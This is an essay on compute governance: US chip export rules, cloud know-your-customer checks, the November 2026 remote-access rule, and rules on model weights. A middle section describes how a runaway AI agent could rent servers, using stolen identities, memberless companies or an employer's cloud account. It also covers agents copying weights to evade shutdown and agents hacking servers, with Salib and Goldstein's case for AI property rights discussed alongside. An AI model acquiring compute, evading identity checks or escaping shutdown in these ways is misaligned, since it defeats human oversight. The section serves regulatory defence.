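# Rules on where AI systems may run and move, and who should oversee them

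## What the rules would govern: chips, data centres, model weights and machines that move

Training and using AI systems takes computing power, or compute, most of which comes from specialised chips in data centres. Governments have begun to regulate AI through this hardware. The United States requires licences for exports of its most advanced chips, and the European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers whose models took more than a set amount of computation to train. Researchers call this approach compute governance, the use of control over chips and data centres to monitor, allocate or restrict AI development and use. Some newer proposals would go further by confining AI systems to licensed sites, letting officials switch them off, or requiring permits for the cars, drones and robots that AI steers.

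The world's stock of AI hardware passed 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026 and needed over 10 gigawatts of power, roughly twice what New York City consumes, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a data-centre chip from the US company Nvidia. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025.

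### From the chip to the robot

Very few companies can make an advanced AI chip. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes a supply chain in which one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Nvidia had more than 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors. A government with influence over any of these companies can require a licence to export chips, and can base the requirement on a chip's performance. US export rules measure this by total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second has a TPP of 16,000.

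A rule could also require chips to count their own operations and halt at a limit. No chip yet has a meter that a regulator could rely on. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed twenty chip-level and facility-level mechanisms and noted that the H100 already has operation counters, but they were designed for debugging and firmware can access them. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop a reliable meter, and another four years before enough of the world's chips would have one.

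The chips then go into a data centre. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling, so the building is hard to hide and its owner needs permits and a power connection. A rule at this stage could require the owner to register the site, get a licence for it, or keep it below a certain size. Registration is the mildest of these, and governments have tried it. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, told companies to report the location and total computing power of very large clusters. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

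AI developers often use data centres that other companies own, which gives a regulator a second party to deal with. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent theirs, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the owners, which it calls compute providers, secure the systems they host, keep records, verify what customers are doing and in some cases enforce the rules. Enforcement could mean refusing to run an unlicensed model or disabling one that has begun to behave like a computer worm. Providers already hold the billing and hardware data that would show how much compute a customer has used, and probably whether the work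 was training.

Training produces an AI model. A program feeds the model text, images or other data, compares its output with the desired output, and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The amount of arithmetic grows with the number of weights, the volume of data and the number of passes over that data. Regulators have used the total as a rough sign of how capable a model will be. The EU AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, and Executive Order 14110 required reports above 10^26. Such a cutoff is called a FLOP threshold, after "floating-point operation", the usual unit of arithmetic in training.

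Running a finished model is called inference. The weights stay fixed while the model turns a user's input into an answer or an action. A large training run may occupy tens of thousands of chips, but Sastry and colleagues estimate that a single copy of the finished model needs "perhaps only a few dozen chips". At that rate, a cluster of 20,000 chips could run several hundred copies at once. Inference still takes a great deal of compute in total because so many people use the models. Amazon's cloud business put it at 90 per cent of its workload. By contrast, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, a leading developer, used about half its compute in 2025 for inference and half for research and training.

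Weights are a computer file. Anyone with the file, ordinary supporting software and enough chips can run the model without the developer's data centre. Some developers publish the file, which makes theirs an open-weight model. Hackers or an employee can also steal a closed model's weights. Engineers can compress a model so that it runs on smaller machines. None of this requires repeating the training run, so someone whom export rules would have barred from assembling the 20,000 chips used to train a model may still be able to run it.

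A rule about weights could require secure storage, or a licence to send the file across a border. The United States wrote such a rule and then dropped it. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to export closed weights trained with 10^26 operations or more, as Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, also planned security conditions for weights stored abroad, according to the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. It exempted open-weight models and any closed model weaker than the best open one. That exemption was hard to avoid, since an export licence does little to control a file that anyone can download. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department told its staff not to enforce the rule, according to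 GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). In November 2026 BIS removed the export category for model weights altogether, as the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

Once a copy is running, rules could govern what it does. Many current systems are AI agents, which take a series of actions using software tools, with little or no human approval for each step. A rule could require logs of those actions, human approval for certain kinds of action, a way to shut the system down, or containment, which means keeping the system from acting outside the computers and networks assigned to it. A shutdown order works only on copies whose host the authorities can find. If an agent has copied its weights to rented chips elsewhere and is running there, shutting down the original does not stop the copy.

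In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) finds that fifteen of twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict models in use are already based on commercial technology. But Ansari rated none adequate against a state that wants to evade them, and most of the readiness depends on companies cooperating.

The last stage is a machine that moves, such as a robot or car. If it takes its instructions from a model in a data centre, rules on the data centre affect it too. But a driverless car cannot wait on a network connection when a child steps into the road, so it carries chips and a model on board. Compute governance can do little about these onboard systems. Sastry and colleagues expected a good deal of inference to happen on small chips in devices such as smartphones. They doubted that any one actor could control those chips and advised regulators to leave small-scale compute alone. Any rule must therefore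 apply to the vehicle or robot itself. It might require a registration number, a permit for certain streets, a speed limit, or a command that stops the machine. For driverless cars, the permit usually refers to an operational design domain, which is the roads, speeds, weather and hours in which the vehicle is designed to operate. Inspection is also difficult, because a machine under AI control can look exactly like one a human is controlling remotely. Sastry and colleagues mention this as a known problem with autonomous weapons.

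### Why compute attracts regulators

Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, made the standard case for governing AI through compute. A developer needs data, algorithms, skilled people and compute, and a regulator could try to act on any of them. They argue that compute is by far the easiest, for four reasons.

Compute is detectable, because big clusters need big buildings and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can easily copy a published algorithm. It is quantifiable, since an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. Its supply chain is also concentrated, running through Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Sastry and colleagues used their own judgement to rate each input, and the trained model that results, on all four properties.

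| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Skilled people | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Few suppliers | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The right-hand column poses the harder problem for anyone deciding where AI may run. Few organisations can produce a frontier model, but once one exists, its copies are hard to find and count. Sastry and colleagues take this as a reason to regulate development as well as use. They argue that regulators will not reliably find every copy, and that even a small deployment can do disproportionate damage. For example, a model needs to design a pathogen only once, because people can then share the design.

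They see three uses for control over compute. The first is visibility, knowing who is building and running advanced systems through reports from cloud companies or an international registry of chips. The second is allocation, where a government can influence which systems get built and when by subsidising chips for universities or for defensive research. The third is enforcement, for instance by cutting off a developer's access to compute if it breaks safety rules, or by building chips that need several parties' consent before carrying out a dangerous training run.

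Tracing compute doesn't restrict anyone by itself, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) separates tracing mechanisms from the legal authority to act on the findings. According to the paper, even tracing needs governance (rules on what to report), enforcement (penalties for failing to disclose) and verification (audits or automated reports), and the whole system risks collapse if any of the three is missing. Present-day tracing is also weaker than the four properties suggest. Satellite images can reveal a data centre but not which model is running inside it. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had all relied on compute figures that developers reported themselves, and that none had an independent technical means of checking them.

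Compute is easy to meter and withhold, which suits whoever already controls it. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that private or state enclosure is therefore the default outcome and shared access the exception. Sastry and colleagues also list concentration of power among the risks, along with threats to privacy and leaks of commercial secrets. The objection seems right, but it bears more on who ends up governing compute than on whether compute can be governed.

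FLOP thresholds are also becoming less effective, because developers can now raise a model's performance after training by letting it reason for longer or try many answers. Ansari notes that the training thresholds in the EU and US regimes, and the looser British benchmarks, place no obligation on inference.

### Who, where and what

Debates about these rules often mix up three questions: which people and companies may use compute, where an AI system may run, and what the system may do or where it may move beyond that place. A rule can settle any one of these without settling the others.

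Most of the law that now restricts access to compute is about people and companies. The clearest example is the US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for advanced chips bound for a data centre that will supply more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, another country under a US arms embargo, or Macau. Two identical data centres in the same city may face different rules because they have different customers. BIS (2026) says the rule aims to stop restricted companies from getting remote access to computing power they could not get through chip shipments. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency had previously advised that renting out computing capacity lay outside the export rules, because the provider sends the user no goods, software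 or technology. Even the compute thresholds in the EU AI Act impose duties on the developer and do not restrict where its model may run.

Rules about place have had less success at the national level. The AI Diffusion Rule, summarised in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), would have capped chip shipments to many countries, but the government never enforced it. The November 2026 rule has one requirement based on place, a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use. But it exempts recipients with a US headquarters or parent if the supplier reports the shipments, so whether a licence is needed also depends on the customer.

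Compute law covers very little of what an AI system may do beyond its data centre. Suppose an American company with every necessary licence runs an agent in an approved American data centre, and the agent breaks into another firm's servers. Laws against hacking still apply to the people responsible, but no rule about chips or customers would have stopped the agent. A delivery robot that runs its model on board raises the same problem on the street, and its chip may be far less powerful than those covered by export rules.

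## Checking who rents computing power, and what happens when the renter is an AI agent

A developer that cannot buy advanced chips can often rent them by the hour from a cloud company and use them from anywhere. In 2023 no US law required the cloud company to verify who that customer was. Banks already had to verify a client's identity before serving them, under know-your-customer (KYC) rules. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed the same duty for companies that rent out very large amounts of AI compute.

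Egan and Heim preferred this to a ban on Chinese customers, which some members of Congress were then proposing. A cloud company can cut off access to a rented chip at any moment, whereas nobody can recall a chip after exporting it. They also feared that a ban would push customers towards clouds outside American control.

### A rule borrowed from banks

The duty would begin at a FLOP threshold, which Egan and Heim suggested setting at about the computation used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, leading models of the time. GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train, so few customers would come near the threshold. Because cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, they can easily keep a running total of each customer's use. Egan and Heim suggested that the companies set warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold, and end access at 100 per cent if the customer had not passed the checks.

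The customer would supply its proof of incorporation, tax number and list of directors. It would also name its beneficial owners, meaning anyone who holds at least a quarter of the company or exercises substantial control over it, and give their dates of birth, home addresses and government identity numbers. The cloud company would check this information against official registries and ask what the computing was for. It would report customers who fit a "high-risk" profile, for example because they appear on a sanctions list, cannot explain where their money comes from, or want far more compute than today's leading models need.

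Banks' experience with reporting rules suggests how checks on cloud customers might go. From 1972 to 1985 US regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Customers then learned to split their deposits to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold, a practice called structuring. An AI developer could likewise split a project among several accounts or cloud companies. Egan and Heim propose that cloud companies share information about their customers, but US antitrust law may restrict this, so the two researchers asked the government for guidance on what competitors may share.

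Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022. Egan and Heim expected cloud companies to spend far less because the threshold would exempt nearly all customers.

### The January 2024 proposal

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a similar rule, though only for foreign customers. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, traces it to two presidential orders. President Trump's order of January 2021 required the department to make US cloud companies verify the identity of foreign account holders, as a defence against hackers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 added reports on training. The proposed rule would have required cloud companies to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large model with capabilities that could help in cyberattacks.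 Each report would have included the customer's name, address, means of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses.

Lu's main criticism is that the proposal gave cloud companies no way to judge whether a model had such capabilities. The companies could not tell from chip-hours, and they normally cannot see their customers' data.

The proposal seems to have stalled. The revocation of Biden's order removed the basis for the training reports, and Lu was still calling the rule a draft in autumn 2025. The identity checks could have gone ahead under Trump's 2021 order, but members of Congress were still trying to create the duty in 2026. A January draft bill by the U.S. Congress (2026) would order the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers and alert the intelligence agencies to certain foreign entities. In June Representatives Josh Gottheimer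 and John Moolenaar announced the *Cloud Security Act* (2026), which targets Chinese customers who rent restricted chips through companies such as Amazon, according to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026). They would have had little need for the bill if the 2024 checks had been in force. The November 2026 export rule now covers some of the same customers.

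None of these measures cover American customers. Heim and colleagues argued for covering them too, at least above the threshold, because a dangerous training run can also take place in the United States.

### What a cloud company can see

Heim and colleagues would have cloud companies do more than check customers' identities. As securers, the companies would guard the buildings, the hardware and the network. Heim and colleagues judge the usual precautions good enough against opportunistic thieves but almost certainly inadequate against state-backed hackers. As record keepers, the companies would retain data on who used how much compute, so that investigators could trace an incident to a person. Verification takes more effort, because the companies would have to check whether customers' activity matches what they declared. Spot checks might be enough for less risky work, with continuous monitoring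 for the rest. As enforcers, the companies could refuse service or take a milder step, such as slowing a job down while someone investigates.

The table below summarises what Heim and colleagues found about each kind of data.

| Data | Does the provider collect it? | What it can establish | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, payment cards, IP addresses | Yes | Identity | Often |
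| Chips ordered and hours used | Yes | Total compute, rough type of work | Hardly or not at all |
| Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes | Total compute, type of work | Yes, probably at some cost in speed |
| Activity inside each machine's chips | Some providers do | Total compute, type of work | Yes, probably at some cost in speed |
| Code and training data | No | Which model is running, what it learned from | Provider normally cannot look |

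Billing records alone are enough to estimate the most computation a customer could have done. If a customer rents 20,000 H100s for 90 days, and each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, the whole order allows at most about 1.6 × 10^26 operations. On paper, that exceeds a threshold of 10^26, though a real training run would run well below the chips' rated speed.

Telling training from inference requires a closer look at chip use and network traffic. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of traffic among them and little traffic to the outside internet. A service that answers users' questions must exchange data with them, and its load should rise and fall with demand. In one experiment they cite, a program trained on records of more than 3,000 computing jobs distinguished ten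 types of AI model with 95 per cent accuracy.

The method would probably be less accurate than that in practice, because the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware, and none of their customers was trying to hide anything. Even at 95 per cent accuracy, a cloud company that classified 1,000 jobs would get about 50 wrong, and some of those errors could send investigators to an innocent customer. Training and inference have also become harder to tell apart since 2024. Developers now do a good deal of training by having a model attempt tasks and rewarding its successes, and the chips are doing inference during the attempts.

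### When a cloud company becomes an arm of the government

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government, so a private company can look through its customers' files without violating it. But if the company searches mainly to help the government, courts may treat it as a government agent and apply the Amendment to the search.

Lu explains that federal appeals courts disagree on the test. Three ask whether the government knew of the search and went along with it, and whether the company meant to help the government or to serve its own ends. Two others require only that the company performed a public function, acted under compulsion or cooperated with the government.

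Most of the relevant cases concern images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online platforms to report such images when they find them but does not require them to search. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), an appeals court held that Google had not acted as a government agent when it compared a user's files with known images, because no statute compelled the comparison. In *United States v. Bebris* (2021), another court accepted Facebook's statement that it had an independent business purpose for monitoring its platform. Lu thinks the January 2024 proposal would have survived on this reasoning, because it required companies to report training runs they knew about but did not require them to search for any.

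A law requiring cloud companies to inspect training data would be harder to defend. The government could argue that inspection only enforces the companies' own terms of service, which already ban malicious use. Lu finds this argument unconvincing where companies began monitoring only because a law required it, and there is no public sign that Amazon, Microsoft or Google examine what their customers train.

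The government can also invoke the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to the telephone numbers a person dials. Lu accepts that it probably covers chip-hours, usage logs and payment details, but argues that encrypted training data is different because the customer has deliberately tried to keep the cloud company from reading it. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption doesn't create Fourth Amendment protection, any more than writing a letter in a foreign language does. Others have answered that anyone can learn a language but nobody can guess a good encryption key. No court has settled the question for data in the cloud.

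Two appeals courts have ruled that investigators needed a warrant to open automatically flagged files that no employee had looked at, and two have ruled the other way. Officials might therefore need a warrant to examine the data behind a training run that only a classifier had flagged.

Lu's distinction between usage records and content seems to me a sound reading of the cases. But it creates a problem for regulators, as she acknowledges, because officials can learn little about what a model can do from the information they can collect most safely.

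### An AI agent as the customer

In a footnote, Egan and Heim raised the possibility that a customer might not be human. They imagined a model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks out more compute, perhaps to copy itself. They wanted cloud companies to confirm that every customer is a legitimate legal entity. Nobody has published a test of their scheme against such an agent, so what follows is inference from the checks they list.

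An agent that applied honestly and in its own name would fail the identity check, because it has no date of birth, identity document or certificate of incorporation. But the scheme would not require these until the agent neared the threshold, and it could run for years without doing so. The threshold is meant to catch the training of models and is far too high to catch one that is only running. If one copy runs on thirty-six H100s, in line with Sastry and colleagues' estimate, it would take almost nine years at full speed to perform 10^25 operations, and nearly ninety to perform 10^26.

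An agent could also lie when it opens an account. Heim and colleagues note that customers can fake much of the information that cloud companies collect at that point. A search of official registries should expose an invented company, but would be less likely to catch an agent using a real person's stolen documents. The agent would also need a card or bank account, and banks carry out their own identity checks, though a stolen card or a reseller that asks few questions might be enough. Egan and Heim propose that cloud companies investigate anyone to whom a customer sublets compute, which would help with resellers.

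An AI agent could hide more easily behind a company. Checks on beneficial owners are designed to identify the people behind a company. When Egan and Heim wrote, most US companies were about to start reporting their owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. The company might not even have an owner. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015) that a person could set up a limited liability company, bind it by contract to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw, leaving it with no members. A cloud company could block that arrangement by requiring a named human owner. A human could still willingly front for the agent, but investigators would then have someone to question.

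Many companies give their AI agents access to the company's cloud account, and an agent could use it to rent extra servers. This is the simplest route because the company has already passed every identity check, so the agent needs no disguise. Only usage monitoring might catch this, if the cloud provider or the customer noticed that spending was higher than the stated project required.

Once the agent is running, the cloud company has little chance of recognising it, because its work would look like the inference that many other customers run. Heim and colleagues found that cloud companies can readily close an account but cannot yet block a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. That kind of inspection is the most exposed to a Fourth Amendment challenge. The warning would probably have to come from a victim or from the developer that lost control of the model. None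 of these checks applies if the agent breaks into servers instead of renting them, as OpenAI's agents did at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

The most useful change would be to check identity on every account that rents AI chips, however small. Egan and Heim suggested something similar, with light checks for all cloud customers and thorough ones above the threshold. Checking every account would give up much of what made their scheme cheap, because cloud companies would have to examine many students, start-ups and hobbyists to stop a few impostors.

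### Identifying the agent itself

A second group of proposals would identify the agent itself, rather than the customer responsible for the account. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced on 9 September 2026, would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US standards agency, to write guidance on finding and controlling agents. According to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), the guidance would explain how organisations can keep a continuous inventory of the agents on their systems, verify who built and operates each one, watch for behaviour outside approved limits, and revoke an agent's access at any time. It would also cover tamper-proof logs of agents' actions, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*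 (2026).

The bill would require federal agencies and contractors to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents, but for other organisations the NIST standards would be guidance. The sponsors' summary concerns agents inside an organisation's own network, and nothing in it would make a cloud company ask whether a new customer is an agent. Gottheimer therefore overstated the bill's reach when he said it "puts a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country", quoted in IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*. His office described the bill as introduced on 9 September, while WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* listed it among bills that lawmakers had announced but not yet formally introduced.

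Researchers have worked out in more detail what an agent's identification might contain. Chan and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose attaching an identifier to each running instance of a system, such as a single chat session. Anyone dealing with that instance could use the identifier to look up, for example, its safety certifications or whom to contact to shut it down. They think identifiers are most worthwhile for systems that can do a lot of damage, such as those that make payments. South and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose extending the login standards that already let a person give one website limited access to an account on another. The added credentials would show which person an agent acts for and what that person has allowed it to do.

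A cloud company could use such credentials to refuse an agent whose owner had not authorised it to rent servers. When an agent uses a company's account, this would work better than any identity check on the company. However, a runaway agent would have no reason to present its credentials and could pose as a human customer. Identification would work against it only if the cloud company refused everyone who could not prove that they were human or that a human had authorised them, which would bring back the burden of checking every customer.

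### If AI systems could own property

All these proposals treat an AI system that rents servers for itself as a failure of control. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein take nearly the opposite view in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They would allow some future AI systems to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, as corporations can. Their argument is based on human safety and does not depend on whether AI systems have feelings.

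Salib and Goldstein consider AI systems that can pursue long-term plans and whose goals conflict with those of humans. Such a system has no lawful way to keep anything it earns, and humans can switch it off or retrain it whenever they like. Humans also have reason to fear the system. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose peace is worth 3 to each side and war 1, while a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5 and leaves the opponent with 0. Attacking brings 5 instead of 3 if the other side is peaceful, and 1 instead of 0 if it is not. Both sides therefore attack and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get from peace.

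Trade could change this if the two sides can make enforceable bargains, because an attack would then destroy their future gains. If trade adds 4 to each side's payoff for peace, keeping the peace is worth 7 and a surprise attack is worth 5. Salib and Goldstein argue that small, repeated transactions suit this purpose because neither side has to trust the other with much at once. They think a bare right not to be harmed would do little because it gives neither side anything to gain from continued dealings. Even with trade, a side that expects an attack does better in this example to attack as well, so peace still depends on each side having some confidence in the other.

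A right to hold money and make contracts would presumably let an AI system rent servers or buy chips. This is an inference from the proposed rights, and a legislature could make an exception, much as it restricts what corporations may buy. Without an exception, an AI system would become the kind of legitimate legal entity that Egan and Heim wanted cloud companies to insist on. A cloud company checking the system's identity would then record its name and accept it as a customer.

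Leaving compute on the open market is a problem for this scheme because an AI system can use it to run more copies of itself. In the example above, if the system spent its earnings on servers until a surprise attack was worth 8 to it, peace, which is worth 7, would no longer be the better choice. Salib and Goldstein's case is strongest if the gains from trade grow faster than the advantage that purchased compute would give an attacker, and nobody yet knows whether they would.

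## The 2026 US rule on remote access to AI chips, and proposals to track where chips are

The customer checks that Egan and Heim proposed never became a general duty for American cloud companies. But since November 2026, US export law has imposed something similar on data centres abroad. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top ten importers of these chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Many of the new data centres there served Chinese renters, and some of the chips probably reached China illegally.

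BIS filed its response for public inspection on 16 November and published it on 19 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that this is an interim final rule, so companies must comply while BIS collects comments until 19 January 2027. As of December 2026 the rule is in force, though BIS could still revise it. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that officials disagreed over whether to issue it.

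### Who needs a licence

The main duty is on the hardware supplier, which needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre in any foreign country if it knows that the data centre gives or will give certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS judges each application individually, and the usual licence exceptions do not apply.

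The duty also applies after the chips are delivered. If a Japanese data centre buys 2,000 H100s for Japanese customers and a year later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, so the data centre needs a licence even though the chips haven't moved. WilmerHale notes that this applies even to operators that did not help import the chips, and that American companies running data centres abroad get no exemption. Suppliers that sell without a licence must warn buyers about the duty, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

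Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. After that they "face future export restrictions", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). This threat presumably matters most to operators that want to buy more American chips. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the rule leaves open which existing arrangements qualify for the 90 days, and another firm, WilmerHale, could not find the prohibition that the licence would lift.

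According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a licence regardless of who will rent them, and when reviewing applications BIS considers how well the country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with American investigators. Suppliers that use the exemption for American recipients must report monthly who received which chips, how many, and where. The Commerce Department can add countries to the list of five. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also describes a new licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies, but the official summary names only the five countries above.

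The data-centre rule exempts one kind of software, the "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products, services or content to users. A Chinese retailer or social media company may rent any amount of compute for such a system if someone reports the arrangement to BIS. The system must be designed and used only for that purpose, and it must not generate new content. A retailer that also ran a chatbot on the same rented chips would lose the exemption.

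### About 760 chips

An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Multiplying by the bit length gives a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Using 16-bit operations gives the same TPP, because the chip performs them at half the rate. Dividing the limit of 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so a data centre may offer Chinese companies up to 757 H100s without a licence. The National Law Review's lawyers worked out the equivalent numbers for other chips.

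| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

This is a small installation by industry standards. By Sastry and colleagues' estimate, 758 H100s draw about one megawatt, excluding networking and cooling. In May 2025 BIS had told exporters to look closely at data centres above ten megawatts. At 10^15 operations a second each, the 758 chips would need five months at full rated speed to perform 10^25 operations, and more than four years to perform 10^26. Real training runs are slower. The threshold therefore covers customers far below the scale of a leading AI developer. It also covers some that only run models, since 758 chips could hold about twenty copies of a model that needs 36 chips.

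Unlike a FLOP threshold, this threshold measures how much computing capacity customers can use at once, regardless of how or for how long they use it. A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s for a year stays below the threshold, while one that rents 800 for a weekend exceeds it despite doing a tiny fraction of the computation.

Splitting chips between buildings may not keep an operator below the threshold, because BIS adds up capacity across "linked data centres", meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data so that they work as one. A network connection is enough to link them. Two sites that each rent 400 H100s to Chinese companies fall below the threshold if they operate separately but exceed it if they pool their capacity. Morrison Foerster advise companies with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves covered customers from the rest.

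It is less clear how BIS treats several small customers in one building. WilmerHale says BIS counts the access that covered "companies" receive, which suggests it adds customers together. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to compute supplied to "a" company, which suggests BIS counts each customer separately. A data centre that rents 80 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese start-ups would need a licence on the first reading but not on the second.

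### Checking the customer's customers

A supplier breaks the rule only if it has "knowledge" of the forbidden use, but the export regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability of such use. BIS also expects the supplier to get information from the data centre about its know-your-customer checks, including whether anyone in a covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of its customers. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before the sale.

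BIS added the ownership checks to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs. Moving a Chinese company's headquarters to Singapore does not by itself free it from the rule, because its ultimate parent may still be in China. Holland & Knight reads the due diligence instructions as covering control as well as ownership. On that reading, a founder in Shanghai who owned few shares in a Singapore company but made all its decisions would count against the company.

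The rule also covers customers with no Chinese owner if they train models for a covered company or supply models to one. If an Indian start-up rents 1,000 H100s to train a model that a Beijing firm has ordered, the data centre is indirectly providing compute to the Beijing firm. The data centre may have no way to find this out. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not give operators the right to ask.

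### The company matters more than the software

According to Katten, whether a rental requires a licence "turns on the end customer". For example, two customers might each rent 1,000 H100s in the same Tokyo data centre. One is a Chinese hospital group training a program to read X-rays, and its rental requires a licence. The other is a Japanese company whose AI agent has begun breaking into other firms' networks. Its rental doesn't require a licence, because the company has no covered parent and does no work for one.

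BIS justifies the rule on the grounds that advanced AI could, for example, help a hostile state develop weapons of mass destruction or coordinate cyber-espionage. It then uses the location of a company's headquarters as a proxy for that danger. This is practical because a supplier can look up a customer's parent company but cannot easily inspect the customer's code. However, the rule burdens harmless uses by Chinese companies and misses dangerous uses by everyone else. BIS can relieve the burden on a harmless user, such as the hospital group, by granting it a licence. It cannot use the rule to stop the dangerous uses it misses, because it would not receive licence applications for them.

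The software's function formally matters only in the exemption for recommender systems. The National Law Review's lawyers conclude that the rule does not cover American data centres, because it concerns exports and chips installed in the United States have not left the country. The hospital group could rent the same 1,000 chips in Virginia without a licence under the rule.

### Country caps and the rule that replaced them

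The November rule also repeals the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have controlled where chips went by dividing countries into groups. Buyers in the United States and 18 allied countries could have bought unlimited quantities, unless they had a parent company in an embargoed country. BIS would have presumptively refused sales to China and the other embargoed countries. According to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), every other country would have had a default cap of 790 million TPP. That is about 50,000 H100s. A country could have doubled its cap by making security commitments to the US government.

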